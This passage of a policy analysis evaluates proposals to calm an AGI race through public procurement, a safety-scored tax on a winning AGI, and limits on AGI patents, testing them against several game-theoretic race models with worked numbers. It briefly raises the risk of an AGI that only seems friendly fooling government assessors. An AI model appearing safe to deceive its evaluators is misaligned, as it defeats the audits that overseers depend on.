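*Public Procurement, the Nature of Innovation, and Growth*, a more recent draft by Arrieta Vidal and Zavala (2026), also suggests that public contracts favour modest improvements. It finds that German firms with more exposure to public procurement were slightly less likely to introduce products new to the market. A rise of one standard deviation in exposure was associated with a fall of 0.20 percentage points in these introductions and a rise of 0.38 percentage points in revenue from existing products. This is a problem for a government that hopes to buy a breakthrough. It is less of a problem for one that wants to reward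 safe, useful AI short of AGI, and may even be an advantage if the contracts draw effort away from the race.

Examples of pre-commercial procurement for AI are small in scale. In the THALEA project of 2015–16, five hospitals in different European countries used the procedure to develop an AI-based telemedicine system for intensive care. Naudé and Dimitri report that the Dutch company NewCompliance afterwards attracted venture capital and sold its product to hospitals in the EU and the United States. They also describe a Danish project that produced robots to disinfect hospitals with ultraviolet light, and a Dutch one that produced an app to reduce traffic jams.

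All three projects succeeded, which shows that the procedure can turn a public need into a working product. But the buyers had well-defined problems and could fairly easily tell whether a solution worked. Naudé and Dimitri do not report what ethical conditions the contracts contained or whether these changed what the firms built. None of the projects required a leading AI developer to slow down or give up a profitable capability.

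Such a developer would also have more bargaining power than most suppliers. Licata finds that many of the model contract clauses that a European Commission network has published for public purchases of AI are too broad to ensure precise results. Some refer to the suppliers' own standards and documents, which could allow the industry to write its own conditions. Buyers may also discover only during the contract whether a system meets its requirements, and by then it can be difficult to replace. Licata expects that only a few highly qualified public buyers will be able to resist terms set by the market. Naudé and Dimitri likewise conclude that governments would have to keep investing in their own AI expertise.

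## Taxing a dangerous AGI, and limiting its patents

A procurement contract binds only the developers that want it, whereas a tax could reach whoever wins the race. To set the rate of the tax that Naudé and Dimitri propose, the government would score the winning AGI on a friendliness index f, from 0 for the most undesirable system to 1 for the most desirable. In their example, the tax rate is

t = 1 − f

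An AGI's owner would keep 80% of its value if the AGI scored 0.8, and nothing if it scored 0.

### How the tax changes spending

A team that expects to pay the tax wins 1 − t instead of 1, but its research costs as much as before. Its competition coefficient therefore falls from a/c − b to (1 − t)a/c − b. The coefficient reaches zero when t = 1 − bc/a, and at that rate or above the team does no research even if it has no rival.

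In the running example, team 1 gives up at a tax of 75% and team 2 at 67%. As before, the calculations for the example are not from the paper. If both teams seek success and expect a 50% tax, team 1's coefficient falls from 6 to 2 and team 2's from 4 to 1. Team 1 then buys 2 units of research instead of 6, and the chance of an AGI falls from 0.30 to 0.20.

Naudé and Dimitri write in their conclusion that taxes and procurement together would raise the amount of research that firms need to compete. In their model, however, a tax lowers it. With no tax, team 1 has to buy at least 4 units to keep team 2 out, but it needs only 1 unit when both teams expect to pay 50%.

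The tax also has to fall on the value of the AGI, not on the owner's profit. If team 1 could deduct its research costs at the same 50% rate, whether it won or lost, the tax would halve both its expected winnings and its costs, so it would still buy 6 units. A large company with other profits to deduct the costs from could probably get close to this under an ordinary profits tax.

When both teams seek profit, the tax can also change the number of racers. The table assumes that both teams expect the same rate.

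| Tax rate | Success-seeking: units bought by team 1 | Chance of an AGI | Profit-seeking: units bought by team 1 | Units bought by team 2 | Chance of an AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | 30% | 1.9 | 0.9 | 22% |
| 25% | 4 | 27% | 1.4 | 0.5 | 18% |
| 50% | 2 | 20% | 0.8 | 0.1 | 12% |
| 60% | 1.2 | 15% | 0.5 | 0 | 8% |
| 75% | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0% |

With profit-seeking teams, team 2 drops out at a tax rate of about 56% and team 1 at 75%, so any rate in between leaves only one team in the race. This supports Naudé and Dimitri's view that policy can reduce the number of teams. But the range is narrow, and a government would need to know the teams' strengths to find it. If team 2's highest chance of success were 0.35 instead of 0.3, the range would start at about 67%.

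### A tax that undoes the prize

Naudé and Dimitri note that the tax is equivalent to a negative second prize. The prize raises a to a + αd and the tax lowers it to (1 − t)a, so the two cancel when ta = αd. For team 1, a 25% tax cancels the prize of 0.2 from the previous section, and the team goes back to buying 6 units. Team 2's a is lower, so cancelling its prize would take a 33% tax.

Recommending both measures therefore looks inconsistent, since the government would pay teams to do more research while taxing them to make them do less. The best reply is that the government should reward safe work and tax unsafe work. Naudé and Dimitri come close to this when they suggest combining a high tax on an unfriendly AGI with public procurement of a friendly one. They think this combination may be their more pertinent recommendation.

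Their equations do not include this combination, but the running example shows how it could work. Suppose team 1 can choose between careless research, which leads to a score of 0.5 and no second prize, and careful research, which leads to a score of 1 and eligibility for that prize but costs more per unit. With the prize alone, a success-seeking team 1 would choose careful research only if it cost up to 25% more. That limit would rise to 100% with the tax alone and 150% with both.

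### Whether the tax makes an AGI safer

In the published model, teams cannot choose how careful to be, so the tax can change which team races but not how safely each team works. Suppose team 1 would score 0.5 and team 2 would score 0.9. Their coefficients are then 2 and 3.4, and team 2, which is safer but weaker, replaces team 1 and races alone, with a 19% chance of building an AGI.

Even this requires team 2's safety score to be more than a third higher than team 1's, to make up for its weaker technology. If team 1 scored 0.5 and team 2 scored 0.6, the less safe team would still race alone. If team 1 scored 0.75 or more, team 2 could not displace it even with a perfect score.

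The tax looks more useful once teams can choose whether to adopt safety measures. A success-seeking team that races alone would adopt any measure that raised its score by a larger percentage than it raised its unit cost. Raising the score from 0.5 to 0.6 is a 20% gain, but raising it from 0.9 to 1 is only an 11% gain. The tax would therefore do the most to improve the most reckless developers, and careful ones would have less reason to improve further.

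The model by Armstrong and colleagues is a harder test because safety slows a team down. If all capabilities are public, the leader is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, then without a tax the leader can hold a safety level of 0.4 and stay in front. Suppose instead that the winner's score equals its safety level, s, so the tax is 1 − s, and that the tax does not change how a losing team values the result. A runner-up that cut its safety to overtake would then keep less of the prize, and the leader could hold a safety level of about 0.85.

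At full enmity, however, where safety is already lowest, the tax has no effect and the leader's safety stays at 0.2. The runner-up then values a rival's victory at zero, so it prefers even a heavily taxed win to losing.

### Scoring an AGI and collecting the tax

Naudé and Dimitri describe f as a numerical indicator set by the government, but they do not explain how to measure it. Developers would have to predict their score years in advance, when deciding how to do the research. The government would also have to avoid being fooled by an AGI that only seemed friendly, a danger that Naudé and Dimitri themselves list. Even a moderate error could put the less safe team back in the lead, as would happen in the example with scores of 0.5 and 0.9 if an assessor mistakenly gave team 1 a score of 0.7.

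The score would also have to come before any disaster. If an AGI destroyed its owner along with everyone else, there would be nothing left to tax, and the owner would already have lost everything. A tax on harmful results could still discourage an owner from monopolising the benefits or using an AGI against others. But to discourage an owner from risking everyone's survival, the government would have to tax the risk itself, before the outcome was known.

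The White House Accord on Super Intelligence would provide some of the necessary institutions. As Gan describes it, each company agrees to have internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, a team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord has no penalties and does not require companies to publish the audit results.

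An auditor can check whether a company ran its tests and acted on the results much more easily than they can rate the friendliness of a new kind of system to the nearest tenth. A tax with two or three broad bands therefore seems more realistic than a continuous scale. The tax authority would still need access to the audits and a way to resolve disputes between assessors.

Collecting the tax could be harder still, because the owner of a technology that dominates all others might refuse to pay. Bova and colleagues raise the same problem for voluntary pledges, warning that a winner could become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings. Naudé and Dimitri write that a high enough tax would be equivalent to nationalising the AGI, but a government too weak to collect a tax could not nationalise the AGI either.

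The tax would restrain teams less during the race if they doubted it would be collected. If they thought there was an even chance of escaping a 50% tax, they would behave as if the rate were 25%, and team 1 would buy 4 units instead of 2. If team 1 thought the chance of collection was below 75%, even a 100% tax would not keep it out of the race.

A charge on research would avoid this problem, since the government could collect it while it was still stronger than the developers. In the model, doubling the unit cost of research reduces research by exactly as much as a 50% tax on winnings. A government could, for example, charge developers for the computing power they use and lower the rate for those with better safety practices. It would then judge how a developer works, which it can observe now, rather than an AGI that does not yet exist.

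### Countries that do not tax

Naudé and Dimitri acknowledge that their tax assumes a single government. They note that tax havens and competition between countries already make older industries hard to tax, and conclude that taxing AI will ultimately require global coordination. But they consider the need "perhaps not acute" in the short term, because a handful of countries do most of the advanced research.

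The running example suggests that they were too relaxed about this. If team 1 pays the tax and team 2 is in a country without one, any rate above 25% makes team 2 the only racer. At 50%, team 2 buys 4 units and has a 20% chance of building an AGI. The chance is the same when both teams pay 50%, but here the AGI would come from a team that the taxing government cannot reach. An agreement is easier when only a few countries have to join, but a single country that stays out can make the tax ineffective.

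In Gan's model of a race between several labs, one lab slowing down alone reduces the risk somewhat. If one of three labs cuts the share of its computing power that goes to capability research from 50% to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. If all three make the same cut as the first lab, it falls to 6%. A tax that reached only one lab would probably have a similarly limited effect.

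### Patents on an AGI's inventions

Naudé and Dimitri base their case for changing patent law on a warning from the World Economic Forum that patents on an AGI's inventions would greatly increase the winner's advantage. They did not include patents in their model and left the subject for future research.

Patents would act like a larger prize. If they raised the value of an AGI by half, team 1's coefficient would rise from 6 to 10 and the chance of an AGI from 30% to 33%. Refusing them would have the same effect as a tax of one-third.

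Naudé and Dimitri also expect patents to attract more teams, but whether they do depends on what the teams want. If all of them seek success, only the strongest team races, however large the prize. If all seek profit, the third team from the previous section would enter only if patents more than tripled the value of an AGI.

One advantage of refusing a patent over imposing a tax is that the government doesn't have to collect anything from the winner. But the owner could keep the inventions secret and profit from them anyway. Banning all AGI patents would also cost the owner of a friendly AGI as much as the owner of a dangerous one, unless the government made an exception for systems that met a safety standard.

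### Whether a smaller prize calms a race

In Naudé and Dimitri's model, a smaller prize reduces research because the costs of research stay the same. In several other models, the size of the prize appears to matter less than the difference between winning and losing, or between winning safely and winning unsafely.

Bova and colleagues show this by adding a windfall clause to Armstrong and colleagues' model. Every firm pledges to donate a share τ of the prize if it wins. A number g measures how little the firms value the donations, from 0 if they value donated money as much as their own winnings to 1 if they consider it worthless.

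The pledge multiplies every firm's payoff by 1 − τg, which doesn't affect safety because it applies to winners and losers alike. But the pledge also multiplies enmity by (1 − τ)/(1 − τg), since losing matters less when part of the prize goes to causes the loser cares about. Lower enmity lets the leader be more careful.

Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2, enmity is 1 and g is 0.4. A 50% pledge raises the leader's safety from 0.20 to 0.32, and a pledge of about 87% raises it to 1. The larger pledge also raises the leader's expected payoff from 0.20 to about 0.65, because removing an 80% chance of disaster more than makes up for keeping less of the prize.

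If the firms consider the donations worthless, enmity stays the same and the pledge does not improve safety. A flat-rate tax would have the same weakness in this model, so it matters how the government spends the revenue. If it promised to spend the money on things the losing firms and their countries valued, firms would have less reason to take risks to win.

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, also find that a smaller prize may change little. In their model, developers repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe work and tend to copy whoever is doing better. Unsafe work is faster by a factor s, but a developer that always chooses it loses everything with probability p. When the final prize far outweighs the earnings along the way, developers are better off all working safely if p exceeds 1 − 1/s, but unsafe work still spreads unless p exceeds 1 − 1/(3s).

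If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, these risk thresholds are 33% and 78%. Below 33%, safety rules lower developers' average payoff. Between 33% and 78%, regulation can make developers better off, and above 78% they choose safety anyway. Han and colleagues call the average payoff "social welfare", but it leaves out people who are not in the race, so a government might reasonably want rules at much lower levels of risk.

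The prize does not appear in either threshold because it raises the rewards of safe and unsafe work in the same proportion. In one of Naudé and Dimitri's examples, the prize is worth 100 per round of the race, while intermediate products bring in 4. A tax on all winners would have to take about 96% of the prize to make it equal to the income from intermediate products. But if the risk were 60%, a tax of more than about 44% on unsafe winners alone would make safe work the more likely choice, according to their formula with the tax added. This result supports their decision to make the tax rate depend on safety.

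These thresholds assume that every developer competes with every other. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) simulated networks in which a few developers have many more connections than the rest. Unsafe work was much less common in these networks, and they suggest that a government could influence a whole industry by regulating a small minority of its developers. Their simulations had at least 100 developers, though, so the result may not apply to a race between five or six.

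In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms keep advancing a technology until each decides to stop, and every advance brings a risk of disaster. A firm wants to continue as long as the next advance would raise its profit by a larger percentage than the risk it adds. A tax that halves all profits leaves these percentages unchanged, so neither firm stops earlier.

How far the technology advances depends on how much a lead increases a firm's share of the market. With one set of Naudé and Dimitri's illustrative numbers, it advances to at most 3.5 units before both firms stop. Halving the effect of a lead on market share lowers this limit to 2.5. A tax whose rate rose with a firm's lead could have a similar effect.

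This limit applies only if each firm sees immediately when the other stops. If the news takes too long to arrive, both firms may race until disaster strikes, and they always do if they have too little trust that a rival would ever stop. In another of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, an endless race becomes possible when the news takes more than 15 units of time on average. If each advance brought half as much extra profit growth, this threshold would rise to 40 under their formula. Weaker rewards for getting ahead could therefore offset some delay in monitoring.

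Reducing the prize has a much larger effect in Gan's model. Each lab there also has an existing business, which keeps its value if another lab wins but loses it in a catastrophe. At first, the prize is worth three times as much as each lab's business. If the prize falls by two-thirds, to equal the business, labs cut the share of their computing power used for capability research from 50% to 8%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%. Raising every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% lowers the chance only to 54%, because the labs respond by racing faster. But the tax would have to fall on the prize alone. If it also took two-thirds of the value of each lab's existing business, the labs would race exactly as hard as before.
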